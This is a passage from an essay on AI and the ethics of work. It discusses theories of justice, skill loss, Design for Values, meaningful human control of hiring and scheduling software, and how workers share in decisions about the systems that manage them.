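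Sen's theory leaves open which capabilities a society should protect. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten that she considers central to human dignity, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public discussion. His answer fits well with a call for deliberation about AI. It also means that a company can't use the theory to work out how much to spend on flat routes until somebody has decided how much the courier's ability to work matters compared with other people's claims.

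### What is each practice for?

Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that no single rule can distribute every good fairly, because different goods mean different things to people. Medical care should go to those who need it and academic prizes to those who do the best work, while people may buy and sell most ordinary goods as they like. Injustice arises when success in one sphere gives someone control over goods in another, as when a rich patient buys her way up a transplant waiting list.

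Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven take from Walzer the idea that social practices have their own goals, values and virtues. One of their examples is citizen science, in which volunteers help with research, for instance by sorting photographs of galaxies or animals. If a company used the volunteers' labels to train a product and kept the results secret, the volunteers would lose no opportunities, and no income, since they never expected any. A theory of justice that covers only the distribution of income and opportunities would have trouble explaining what was wrong. On Walzer's view, the company would be treating work that people gave to science, where researchers share their findings and credit those who helped, as a commercial input.

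Paying the volunteers might not fix this. They may have joined to help scientists discover something, and a few cents per galaxy would not make up for keeping the results secret. Payment could even turn a hobby into badly paid piecework. Publishing the findings and crediting the volunteers would respect the practice better.

Walzer's approach is harder to apply to delivering takeaways, which has few standards of its own beyond bringing the right food while it is still warm. The kind of business also matters. Bieber (2022), in *Labour Justice in the Platform Economy*, argues that platform companies, which sell a service and buy the labour to provide it, threaten justice in different ways from broker platforms, which only bring buyers and sellers together. A broker can plausibly say it runs a market. A company that sells delivered meals, sets the price and closes couriers' accounts looks more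 like an employer, and people can judge it as one.

Walzer's and Sen's approaches also correct each other's weaknesses. A practice's traditional standards may exclude people, as science did when only those with degrees and laboratories could take part, and Sen's focus on capabilities shows who is missing. But a project could greatly expand what volunteers are able to do and still be bad science, so the standards of the practice are also needed to judge it.

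### Who deserves a return on what people know?

Santoni de Sio, Almeida and van den Hoven want to extend the usual idea of capital, which covers money, machines and buildings, to include mental capacities, because AI businesses draw value from them. A courier who finds a shortcut through a courtyard can improve the map that the app gives to every other courier. The company pays for one delivery and gets an asset that saves time on thousands more. Santoni de Sio's 2024 survey article, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work: Mapping the Ethical Issues*, calls one form of this "hidden labour", meaning valuable work that nobody properly recognises, rewards or protects, and that technology companies profit from unfairly. An essay from Loyola University Chicago describes the wider trend as capital "gaining access to skill without granting labour access to capital."

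If the argument is right, the people whose knowledge improves an AI system have a claim on its earnings, but it is hard to say how large that claim is. If a company divided $10 billion among a billion users, each would get only $10. Few users could show how much their own clicks had contributed.

The claim is stronger when a small, known group supplies the knowledge. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom received suggestions from an AI system trained on earlier conversations. The system seems to have passed the best agents' habits on to the others. The best agents gained little from it, and the company generally did not pay them for in effect teaching it. They could reasonably ask for a bonus, or for a say in how the company uses their calls.

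For larger groups, a collective return is more practical. Casilli (2025), in *My new book Waiting for Robots is out now*, quotes a review that describes his proposal for a "universal digital income" drawn from technology companies' profits. The reasons for this proposal conflict with those for Van Parijs's basic income, though the two may look alike. Van Parijs and Vanderborght deny that today's workers created all of today's output or are entitled to keep all of it. On their view, a hermit who has never been online has the same claim to the common inheritance as the courier who found the shortcut, whereas an argument from mental capital seems to favour the courier.

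Van Parijs and Vanderborght think that basic entitlements should not depend on contribution, but that benefits within a particular cooperative venture, such as Wikipedia, should match contributions. So the hermit and the courier could receive the same basic income, and the courier could also have a claim against the company that uses her shortcut. They admit that it is hard to say where cooperative ventures end and the basic structure of society begins, especially when people produce for a market.

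Naastepad and Houghton Budd define capital as human intelligence applied to work. When an idea becomes a machine that saves labour, the money that used to pay for that labour becomes profit, which they call freed capital. They want this money to fund the abilities of the people whose work the machine replaced, who might become teachers, nurses or musicians. If a warehouse saved a million euros a year in wages, the displaced pickers would have the first claim on that money, whether or not they had taught the machine anything. One weakness of this proposal is that if the warehouse's competitors buy the same machines, much of the saving may go to customers as lower prices.

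### Achievement and skill

Compensation cannot easily replace what people value in the work itself. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Work, Play, Reality* describes achievement as using one's powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end, and working with colleagues on a common project as an important form of friendship. It adds that achievement supports justified self-esteem, which helps citizens see one another as equals.

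John Danaher and Sven Nyholm (2021), in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap*, argue that AI threatens this good. An *achievement gap*, the reverse of a responsibility gap, opens when work has a valuable result but nobody can properly take credit for it. A radiologist who approves an AI's correct diagnosis has helped the patient, but if she only clicked "accept", she can take little credit. She could still get the blame for a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

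Using a powerful tool doesn't always reduce achievement. A photographer with autofocus can still take a great picture, because the hard part is seeing what to photograph. The radiologist might spend the time she saves on the scans the software handles poorly. Whether she can depends largely on her hospital, which might instead give her twice as many scans to approve.

She also needs to stay skilled enough to notice what the software misses, and studies published since 2025 give mixed results on this. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Working without the AI, these doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop, but it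 suggests that even experts can lose a skill within months.

Beginners who use AI may never learn the skills their work requires. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it, and they were not significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it write the code.

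The customer-support study found the opposite effect. Agents with the AI system resolved about 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced improved most. When the system went down, agents who had used it for some time still worked faster than before they had it, so they had probably learned from it. They read each suggestion and decided what to tell the customer, which gave them much more practice than programmers get when they hand over the whole task.

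These studies concern different jobs and mostly short periods, so they can't show what AI does to skill in general, but they support the view that design matters. An employer can choose a tool that explains its suggestions, or schedule some work without it, much as pilots practise flying by hand. It is harder to preserve skill through design when an AI agent does a whole day's work alone, because the worker sees only the result.

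### Should the state favour good work?

Liberals often hold that a state should be neutral between different ideas of the good life. A clerk may want a dull job that pays well and ends at four, because she cares most about her choir. If the government taxes her employer's software to protect more challenging work, it seems to favour people who find meaning in their jobs over people who find it elsewhere. Van Parijs and Vanderborght argue that basic income has the advantage of being neutral, because it does not rely on any particular view of how to live.

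Walzer's side of the Delft argument is vulnerable to this objection because people disagree about what practices are for. Sen's side is less vulnerable because a capability is an option, and the clerk can have the option of challenging work without taking it, just as a well-fed person can fast. Place (2025), in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work*, offers another answer to the objection. Rawls held that citizens have two "moral powers", the ability to act on a sense of justice and to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Place argues that a liberal can care about autonomy, domination and alienation at work when these affect the moral powers. The state could then support a social minimum, worker voice and opportunities to co-own property, but workers could still give up interesting work for something they valued more.

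This seems about right as a limit on what the state may impose, but, as Celentano's argument helps to show, it doesn't justify leaving automation to the market. She treats the division of labour and automation as part of what Rawls called the basic structure of society, because they shape people's aims, character and chances in life. If most employers automate the interesting parts of a trade, people who want that kind of work lose the option without agreeing to any trade-off. A government that does nothing is not neutral towards them. But protecting the option may raise prices for the clerk, so liberals still have to decide how much she should pay for other people's choice of work.

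### Would less work be better?

Danaher thinks work is structurally bad and that people should welcome the chance to withdraw from it. In a fully automated world, they could enjoy activities for their own sake, much as they enjoy games. Spencer (2026), in *Rethinking the economics of AI*, doesn't go so far, but he complains that prominent economists have lost interest in shorter hours. For example, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued against basic income because it provides money but not work. As Spencer reads them, they imply that even a job in an Amazon warehouse is better than none. He replies that work can also damage people's well-being, and that AI has already created more low-paid, closely monitored jobs. Defenders of good work should take the case for shorter hours seriously, because cutting a warehouse picker's week from 40 hours to 30 with no loss of pay might do more for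 her than making all 40 hours slightly more meaningful.

In *Productive Justice in the 'Post-Work Future'*, Althorpe and Finneron-Burns ask what people would lose if machines did most work, paid and unpaid. They define work as activity that meets other people's needs, so it includes raising children but not jogging. They examine five benefits of work: income, self-development, community, meaning and social contribution. A basic income could replace wages, and people could develop their skills, find company and pursue meaningful projects in their free time. The first four benefits therefore depend on work only because people now spend so much of their lives on it.

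Contributing to what others need is different, because on this definition it is work. Althorpe and Finneron-Burns accept that a post-work society would have less of it, but suggest that this may no longer matter when machines meet most needs. Whether it matters depends on how much value a theory of justice gives to contribution. For a nurse who wants to be useful, contributing less would be a loss that a hobby might not make up for.

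Their conclusion applies only to a distant future, and they do not address what technology is doing to jobs now. Many people still depend on their jobs for all five benefits, and a picker who loses his job at 55 cannot wait for a society in which he would not need one.

Some work would remain even in that future, particularly care that depends on affection and attention. Celentano calls this the "somebody's got to do it" problem and points out that redistributing income cannot solve it. Suppose 100 adults live in a village where machines do everything except 400 hours of care a week. If they shared the care equally, each would do four hours. If 20 women do all of it, they work 20 hours each while the other 80 adults do none, and paying all 100 a basic income would not change how the work is divided.

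Althorpe and Finneron-Burns conclude that justice would require people to share the burdens of care equally. Celentano would go further and arrange automation so that everyone has meaningful work. Both proposals again face the liberal objection, because some people may hate caring for others or be bad at it, and those in their care would suffer too. Van Parijs and Vanderborght would instead let carers refuse the work until the pay rose. That could work in a care home, where an employer has to find staff. But a daughter who looks after her father at home has no employer to bargain with, and if she refuses, he may have nobody else to care for him.

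## How are control and other values turned into design requirements?

A daughter who looks after her father at home might be glad of a machine that lifts him out of bed, but less glad if it also sent a care agency a record of when she got up. Engineers decide on such features long before she sees the machine. Design for Values, an approach van den Hoven helped develop, is meant to base those decisions deliberately on moral values.

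In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) uses the title term for a family of approaches that includes value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed since the 1980s, at first for human-computer interaction. All of these approaches assume that technology is not neutral, so a product's effects depend on how engineers design it as well as on how people use it. Designers also have to separate moral values from other things people care about. Some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that gives a designer no reason to build discrimination into a product. So designers need to ask people what they value and then examine the answers.

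### From a value to a test

Engineers can't program a value such as fairness directly, so in 2013 Van de Poel proposed a three-level hierarchy for turning values into design requirements. A value is a general statement of what is good, a norm is what respecting that value involves in a particular setting, and a design requirement is specific enough to build and check. Delft Design for Values (2018), in an account of a lecture, mentions one of his examples, a system for keeping chickens. The value might be animal welfare, the norm might be that hens have enough room, and the requirement might be a minimum floor area for each hen.

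A supermarket could do the same for software that schedules shifts:

| Level | In the scheduling system |
|---|---|
| Value | Workers' freedom to plan their own lives |
| Norm | Workers should know their hours early enough to arrange the rest of their week |
| Requirement | The program publishes each rota at least 14 days ahead and changes a published shift only if the worker agrees |
| Test | Ten days ahead, a tester tries to move a Saturday shift without the worker's agreement, and the program must refuse |

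Designers can also work from the bottom up by asking what each requirement is for, which is useful with existing software. Suppose the supermarket's current program gives the best shifts to people who have accepted the most late changes. When asked what that rule is for, the manager says it keeps the tills staffed. The rule has therefore put staffing the tills ahead of workers' plans for years, although nobody ever wrote down that priority.

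IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* points out that the steps between the levels are not deductions. In its example, autonomy leads to the norm of not steering users' decisions, and then to the requirement that a system always show users their options. Other designers could start from autonomy and reach different requirements. Similarly, the idea of planning one's life doesn't imply 14 days' notice rather than 10 or 21, so somebody has to choose a number and defend it. They also have to ask whether the requirement is enough. A program could pass the supermarket's test while putting everyone on split shifts six days a week. Workers would know their hours in good time but still have little freedom to plan anything, so the value needs further norms, for instance about days off.

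Designers have to decide what a value means before they write any norms. Van de Poel distinguishes three ideas of privacy and shows that each would lead to a different health app. They would also lead to different scheduling programs. Suppose a worker needs Tuesday afternoons free for medical treatment. If privacy means secrecy, the program should record only that she is unavailable. If it means control over one's information, she should be able to choose who sees the reason, and change her mind later. If it means what the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, information should go only where the norms of the setting allow, so the program could show the reason to the company nurse but not to the store manager.

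Values also conflict. If a cashier calls in sick at seven in the morning, the supermarket may be unable to staff its tills without breaking its promise of predictable hours. Van de Poel lists four ways of handling such conflicts. The supermarket could *optimise*, by putting a price on every late change and every closed till and minimising the total. It could *satisfice*, by setting a minimum for each value, such as three tills always open and no more than one late change per person a month. It could *respecify* predictability to mean that nobody has to accept a late change, and offer the empty shift to volunteers at a higher rate. Or it could *innovate*, perhaps with a paid standby team that several branches share.

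Putting a price on late changes is probably the riskiest of these for workers, because an employer that finds the price low can pay it every week. A minimum protects them better, though it gives the employer no reason to exceed it. Asking for volunteers seems fairer than either, provided that workers who refuse are not penalized later. But the manager and the cashiers may disagree about which is fairest. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of whoever has most power, so it matters who takes part in the design.

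Some effects appear only after people start using a product. Van de Poel gives the example of an energy-saving product that is cheaper to run, so people use it more and cancel out the saving. Similarly, if staff can easily swap shifts, managers might plan rotas carelessly because they know staff will sort out the problems among themselves.

### Which parts of a job can a machine take over?

These methods help to design a machine for a task, but they don't settle whether a machine should do the task at all. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) proposes the nature-of-activities approach to answer that question. Santoni de Sio first developed the approach with other colleagues for the debate about performance-enhancing technologies.

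The first step in the method is to identify the point of an activity. An activity is *goal-directed* if its main point is a result outside the activity, as with surgery or an ordinary car journey. It is *practice-oriented* if its main point lies largely in doing it, as with running round a track for enjoyment. Most work is partly one and partly the other, so the method requires a close description of each part of a job.

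Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe use the example of lifting a patient out of bed. If the task is defined by its result, a robot could do it by raising the patient safely at a certain angle, speed and force, and putting them down in a wheelchair. But patients are vulnerable while being lifted, and they have to learn to trust the nurse, who has to show that she deserves it. This relationship is valuable in itself. It also affects later treatment, because patients who trust their carers are more likely to be honest about symptoms and to take their medicine.

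Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe conclude that people may delegate the goal-directed part of care to a robot, as long as they make sure it does not also take over the practice-oriented part. A designer could meet this condition with a hoist that bears the patient's weight while the nurse stands beside him, controls the speed and talks to him. A machine that lifted him while the nurse was in another room would do the same physical work, but he would lose contact with her.

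They think using a robot may be more ethical than not using one for some tasks. Their other example is collecting urine samples, for which they discuss a robot known as the "wee-bot". The task is mainly meant to produce a usable sample, and some patients might be less embarrassed with a machine.

Drawing up a rota for 60 people is also mostly goal-directed, and few managers would miss doing it. Telling a cashier that she has to work on her son's birthday is different, because she can explain why the day matters, the manager can look for a swap, and each learns something about the other. A supermarket could therefore let software draft the rota and leave conversations like this to the manager.

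A weakness of this approach is that the answer depends on how closely someone describes the task. "Moving the patient" and "gaining the patient's trust" can both truthfully describe the same two minutes, and a hospital that wants to save money will prefer the first. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe accept that deciding to use a robot is still a moral decision that requires people to balance several values. Their method makes some of those values harder to overlook, but it cannot make a hospital care about them. If managers respond to a new hoist by halving the number of nurses, the bedside conversation disappears anyway.

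In *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of teams in which people work with swarms of machines in emergencies, teams are expected to distinguish moral tasks for people from technical tasks for machines. The example of lifting suggests that this division often has to be made within a single task. The part done by people may matter to the worker as well as the patient, since using a skill is part of what makes work good.

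### Four properties and a hiring system

Designers can use a hierarchy for any value, including control. For control, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, proposed four properties that would help a system satisfy tracking and tracing, and applied them to automated cars and an invented hiring system.

In the hiring example, applicants record video answers to an employer's questions. Software scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice for traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. Its developers trained it on interviews with the employer's current staff and on their annual appraisals. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software lists everyone who reaches it. Applicants never see their scores, and neither they nor the employer gets an explanation. The employer likes the system because it is cheap. It also expects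 the system to discriminate less than human screeners and so make the workforce more diverse.

The system needs an explicit *moral operational design domain*. Carmakers use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated car is able to drive, such as certain roads and weather. The moral version adds the conditions in which the system ought to operate. People know without instructions that a hammer can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. The proper limits of hiring software are less obvious, so designers have to find them through interviews, workshops and past cases. The employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants may want a say in how they present themselves.

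The designer then has to keep the software inside those limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of aircraft that block any pilot command that would take the plane outside its safe range. The hiring system could similarly send some applications to a person without scoring them, for example when the applicant has a speech impediment or when the software has no training data for the job, and log each case with the reason. If workshop participants conclude that a face is poor evidence of conscientiousness, the designer should forbid scoring facial expressions, even if the software can do it easily. People might also decide that a particular employer should not use the software at all.

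### What does a score of 82 for teamwork mean?

People and software also need *compatible representations* of the task and of each other. If a driver believes the car is steering while the car's program treats the driver as in control, nobody is steering. In hiring, compatibility matters most for what counts as competence, and it is hardest to achieve for qualities like teamwork and creativity, whose meaning varies from job to job.

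The employer might think teamwork means telling a colleague about a mistake before a customer finds it. But the software learned from appraisals of current staff, so its teamwork score may reflect anything that well-rated employees have in common, such as a local accent or a habit of saying "we". A recruiter who sees a score of 82 will probably assume it measures what the employer means by teamwork.

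To prevent this, the designer could define the trait for each job, provide sample answers, and have experienced interviewers rate some recordings without seeing the software's scores. If their ratings differ from those scores, the system should not display that trait. When it displays a score, it should also show which parts of the applicant's answers the score depends on. The log should record which definition was in effect at the time.

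Software can use techniques such as inverse reinforcement learning to infer what an employer wants from the employer's past choices. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues doubt that this technique is enough, because people don't act as rationally as it assumes. If an employer has always hired in a hurry, the software may reproduce the effects of the hurry as though the employer had wanted them.

### One minute for each applicant

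A person who is responsible for a system also needs the *ability and authority* to control it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take a rule for this from earlier research on people and machines by Flemisch and others:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Ability includes skill, but also information, tools and time. Authority is the control that the system and the organisation allow a person to exercise. The symbols don't stand for quantities that anyone could measure in a common unit. They mean that people should have authority only over what they are able to control, and should be responsible only for what they have authority over. (A later sentence in the paper reverses the relation between ability and authority, apparently by mistake.)

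Suppose a recruiter has five hours to approve or overrule 300 recommendations from the video system. If each interview lasts ten minutes, she can watch only 30 in that time, so she has authority over 300 decisions but the ability to judge only a tenth of them. If her employer also makes her responsible for all 300, it has put her in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

The employer could increase the capacity for checking by giving ten recruiters five hours each. It could also reduce what the recruiter has to answer for. If she watches 30 interviews chosen at random, she will miss many individual mistakes but will probably notice a common one. If 30 of the 300 recommendations are wrong, her sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 27% if only three are wrong. So if she can recognise a bad recommendation, it is fair to hold her responsible for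 reporting a widespread fault, but not for every applicant the system wrongly rejects. Whoever set her workload has to answer for those rejections.

A designer could build much of this into the software. It could limit each reviewer's queue to the number of interviews they can review in a working day, and show the recording beside the score. It could log whether the reviewer opened the recording, and it should not have a button that approves everything at once. The employer also needs to receive the scores before the selection is over to have any control over it. Applicants need some way to affect the result too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues observe that without any feedback, applicants are much less able to represent themselves. The system could at least let them correct errors in the transcript of their answers.

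The rule has a loophole, since an employer could satisfy it by making nobody responsible for anything.

### Who set the pass mark?

*Explicit links* between the software's actions and human decisions help close that loophole. A forward link exists when people who make a morally important decision know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if software will carry it out. A backward link exists when anyone who looks into an outcome can readily find the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, but they want people to be able to inspect the links.

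Suppose the system rejects an applicant with a score of 61. For the backward link, the log should connect the rejection to the pass mark of 65, the head of recruitment who raised it from 60 in March, and her stated reason. It should also record who chose staff appraisals as training data. That person may work for the supplier, so the log has to cover more than one company.

The forward link has to exist before the new pass mark takes effect. A screen could show the head of recruitment how many more of last year's applicants it would have excluded, and from which groups, before she confirms the decision in her own name. The designer would forbid anonymous changes and shared passwords. A value hierarchy helps with both links because it connects each requirement to the norm and value behind it, so an investigator can later find out why the requirement exists.

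Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate the danger of missing links with a door closer, an example from sociology. The device shuts the door gently even when people barge through, so they have in effect delegated some of their politeness to it. The employer in the hiring example has delegated fairness to the software, which is much more serious. Somebody should make that decision knowingly and be named as responsible for it.

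### What the properties leave open

The four properties came out of structured brainstorming. A group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers, ethnographers and designers chose meaningful human control as the value they wanted, and tracking and tracing as the way to achieve it. They generated ideas for solutions and sorted them into themes. This was a sensible way to begin, but it produced a checklist rather than a tested standard, and another group might have arrived at a different number of properties.

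Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary for meaningful human control, but not sufficient. Each property is a matter of degree, and they leave open how much of it is enough. They say the properties don't translate directly into design guidelines, because the right measures depend on the system. An inspector could use the paper to find faults in the hiring system, but not to certify that it was acceptable.

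The claim that all four are necessary may be too strong. In a small shop, the owner might understand the scheduling program well, be its only user, and tell the staff their hours herself. Everyone would know who had decided what, so a formal log would add very little.

The boundaries of the moral domain will also stay blurred, because people disagree about moral reasons and cannot quantify most of them. An applicant with a strong accent might be inside or outside the hiring system's domain, depending on how well the software handles the accent and how much risk of unfairness people will accept. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want people, not the software, to decide when the system may depart from the boundaries. This is harder with the kind of AI agents that Baum and colleagues discuss. An agent told to fill a vacancy might search applicants' social media, which nobody had considered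 when defining the domain.

Values can also conflict within the four properties. The log that shows whether the recruiter opened each recording protects applicants, but it also lets her manager monitor her minute by minute. Detailed explanations of scores help honest applicants correct mistakes, but they also help others rehearse answers that score well.

A system under human control is not necessarily good, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the commander showed. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore treat control as one of several aims, including human rights and environmental sustainability.

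### Attempts to measure control

Researchers have begun to apply and measure these ideas, mostly in driving and emergency work. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews progress in defence, automated driving and healthcare, where Calvert judged work to be further advanced than in fields such as energy and manufacturing. It describes a model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control.

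Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, reported that designers of human-robot teams had no such score, and asked five experts how one might work. They then built one for an experiment in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), in which 72 people supervised two software agents in simulated fires. Each agent estimated how morally sensitive a decision was, for example whether to send firefighters into a burning building to rescue someone. It made the less sensitive decisions itself and passed the others to the participant, who could always take a decision back. One agent left 71% of decisions to the participant and the other left 19%.

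The researchers measured five things on a scale from 0 to 1: how much control participants felt they had, how well they followed the situation, how well they understood the agent, how appropriately they intervened, and how responsible they felt. The lowest of the five became the score for meaningful human control. This makes sense because strength in one respect doesn't make up for weakness in another. Someone who scored 0.9 on four measures and 0.2 on understanding the agent would average 0.76 but wouldn't know what the agent was about to do. The drawback is that the five scales are not really comparable. A 0.5 on a quiz may mean something very different from a 0.5 on a questionnaire about feelings.

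Participants had significantly more control, by this measure, over the agent that left more decisions to them. When the agents explained the possible consequences of a decision, participants took more decisions back, but their control scores did not rise significantly. Poor understanding of the agent was the most common reason for a low score, at 39% of cases. Only 53% of participants noticed the difference between the two agents. These results support the demand for compatible representations, but the participants were mostly young and well educated, came from the researchers' university and personal contacts, and spent only about an hour on the study.

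A second experiment based its questions on the properties themselves. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people from the Delft University of Technology community in a driving simulator. The car steered itself past slower traffic, but on every automated trip it headed towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene. In one mode, driver and car steered together through forces on the wheel. In the other, the car gave up control whenever the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. After each trip, drivers rated how much they had felt in control, understood and responsible. The researchers did not measure the moral domain, because they had made it identical in both modes.

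George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between what drivers did and how they felt, but the data confirmed only one. The more a driver and the car pulled against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers who reacted later to the danger felt *more* in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers treat all these results as preliminary evidence about their method because the drivers were few and similar to one another.

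The researchers' most useful finding for designers may be that drivers felt understood when the car steered gently, even though it was only following a prerecorded path. A software company could likewise make a hiring tool so smooth to use that recruiters felt in control of it, without giving them any more time or information. Questionnaires about control therefore need to be paired with evidence of what people can actually do.

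Interviews can show where control fails in real use, although they don't produce a score. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, drew on interviews with Tesla users. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts their number at 103 and reports that the study found gaps between what users expected and what the cars did, and that users didn't consistently follow the required procedures.

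Suryana's dissertation translates human reasons into a form that software can process, and adds a supervisory layer that checks a car's planned movements against them. The layer works alongside the car's existing planning and control software, so engineers don't have to design a new controller. If the supermarket cannot change its supplier's scheduling program, it might similarly add a separate check that rejects any rota that breaks the 14-day rule before the staff see it.

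None of these studies tested the properties on employees doing their ordinary jobs, and no other study seems to have done so. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* comes closest to ordinary work. It recommends that people who use AI to write software be accountable only for what they control, citing Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues in support, but it doesn't test whether the rule improves anything. An employer could begin such a test cheaply by comparing the number of recommendations each reviewer receives with the minutes available to check them.

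## How can workers share in decisions about the systems that manage them?

An employer can design a scheduling program around freedom, privacy and predictability without asking any cashiers what they want. *Cornelius Castoriadis’ agonistic theory of the future of work*, an article about people who do small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk, argues that most research on values in design studies how professional ethicists and software designers can protect users from harm, and hardly shows how users or workers steer technology themselves. The article gives the Delft group's work on labour as an example, but also cites it for the point that debates about the future of work too often take new technology as given.

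The criticism is partly fair. The Delft group calls for inclusive deliberation, but the experts who drew up the four properties of meaningful human control did not include recruiters or job applicants.

Castoriadis, a Greek-French philosopher who wrote about French factories in the 1950s, gave a practical reason to involve workers in decisions. Managers keep decisions to themselves but cannot learn everything workers know, partly because workers cannot or will not tell them some of it. So managers make mistakes, and workers quietly organise among themselves to correct them.

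Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas used to choose the order in which they cleaned their rooms, until an employer introduced a phone app that chose it for them. *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Culinary Union responded. Housekeepers wrote down where the app sent them and used the notes to map their zigzag routes. The union also obtained the app's data, and a member's son wrote a script to search it for housekeepers who had cleaned more rooms than the union contract allowed. Within a couple of months the union had found hundreds of cases. The housekeepers then brought the app's developers into the negotiations and showed them the maps. The resulting agreement gave housekeepers back their discretion and made it easier for the union to spot excessive workloads.

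### Asking workers to redesign the software

The housekeepers corrected an app that was already making their work harder. In co-design, also called participatory design, workers help design a system or an alternative to it.

In *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*, Zhang, Boltz and colleagues (2022) worked with 24 American ride-hail drivers on redesigning the systems that manage them. Twenty of the drivers needed the income for basic expenses. In focus groups and interviews, drivers compared pairs of ride requests, first with the information Uber shows and then with extra details, such as how often the passenger cancels. Sixteen drivers then took part in design sessions. The researchers presented five situations that drivers had complained about, such as a passenger's false accusation, and small groups had ten minutes to improve each one. They could change the app,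 invent a separate one, or find a way for drivers to share information.

Many ideas concerned Quests, the bonuses Uber pays for completing a set number of rides in a set time. A driver who chose a Quest could not switch to another, and one who completed 98% of the rides got no bonus. One participant proposed a "build your own Quest", in which drivers would choose the conditions, such as airport trips or late nights, and Uber would set the bonus based on its demand forecast. Others wanted partial bonuses for unfinished Quests, so that drivers wouldn't have to keep driving while exhausted to avoid losing the whole bonus.

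The drivers considered the company's interests more than the researchers had expected. They wanted enough information to decide whether to take a trip, but did not insist on seeing the whole algorithm. Zhang and colleagues call this "translucency".

Some of these ideas would affect people who were not there. For example, one driver wanted to see short labels from other drivers saying that a passenger had been rude or late. A passenger might reasonably want to know who wrote the label and how to remove it. *Navigating Multi-Stakeholder Incentives and Preferences* (2023) deals with this problem by bringing workers and two other groups with a stake in gig work into the design process.

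A narrower method is to ask workers what they prefer and leave the design to engineers. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues interviewed 25 workers as they used a web tool to rank and compare work schedules. They wanted to find out whether software could learn a model of the workers' well-being. A cashier could use such a tool to show that she prefers two late shifts to one split shift, but not to say that the store needs more staff.

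Co-design can also be too removed from real workplaces. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024) objects that studies of workers' needs have relied on speculative scenarios and artificial exercises instead of evaluating the platforms' existing designs. Zhang and colleagues did at least start from features their drivers used every day, but nobody has built the version of Quest those drivers designed and tested whether it makes drivers less tired.

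### How needs change with the role of the AI

A driver who gets orders from an app and a doctor who gets advice from one have different needs. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) looked for a pattern in such differences in *From Tool to Agent*. They interviewed 16 American workers at work for about 90 minutes each, and the workers also demonstrated the software. Six were doctors, five worked in banking, and five used systems that allocated work or recommended management decisions. Two of those last five were crew members at a chain where software assigned people to stations.

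The doctors saw AI as an *assistant* that might flag something on a scan, but they made the decision, so they wanted help checking its advice. One radiologist wanted a warning when poor image quality or unfamiliar data made the software less reliable. Experienced doctors wanted brief signals and trainees needed fuller reasons to learn from, but the software gave everyone the same information.

In banking, AI was an *arbiter* that approved or refused loans, and staff had to explain its decisions to customers. One loan officer saw it approve a customer but refuse that customer's friend, whose application was very similar. The officer could only apologize. The bankers wanted reasons they could give customers, including what a customer could change to get a different decision. They also wanted a way to record circumstances the system had missed, such as a natural disaster that had caused a bankruptcy.

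In the third group, AI was a *manager*, because staff had to justify departing from its output. Even a recruiting director, formally free to reject a recommendation, said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". One crew member wanted to know why the same colleague always worked at the bar, and whether speed was the reason. Explaining one morning's assignments would not have answered him. He also missed his earlier conversations with managers and colleagues, in which workers had learned the job and negotiated exceptions.

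Lee and colleagues call the bankers' problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers still have to answer for a decision after the power to make it has moved to the software. This breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority. The remedy depends on the worker's role, since a detailed explanation of each output might help a trainee doctor but would do little for the crew member.

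The study is small, and each role corresponds to roughly one industry, so the bankers may have wanted reasons because bank customers ask for them, regardless of what the software does. The title is also a little misleading, because Lee and colleagues compared people in different jobs and did not follow anyone while a tool turned into an agent. By "agent" they mean a system with a consequential role in the work, which may be technically simple. It is therefore still unclear whether the same needs arise when an AI agent works alone for a whole day.

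### Works councils, experts and agreements

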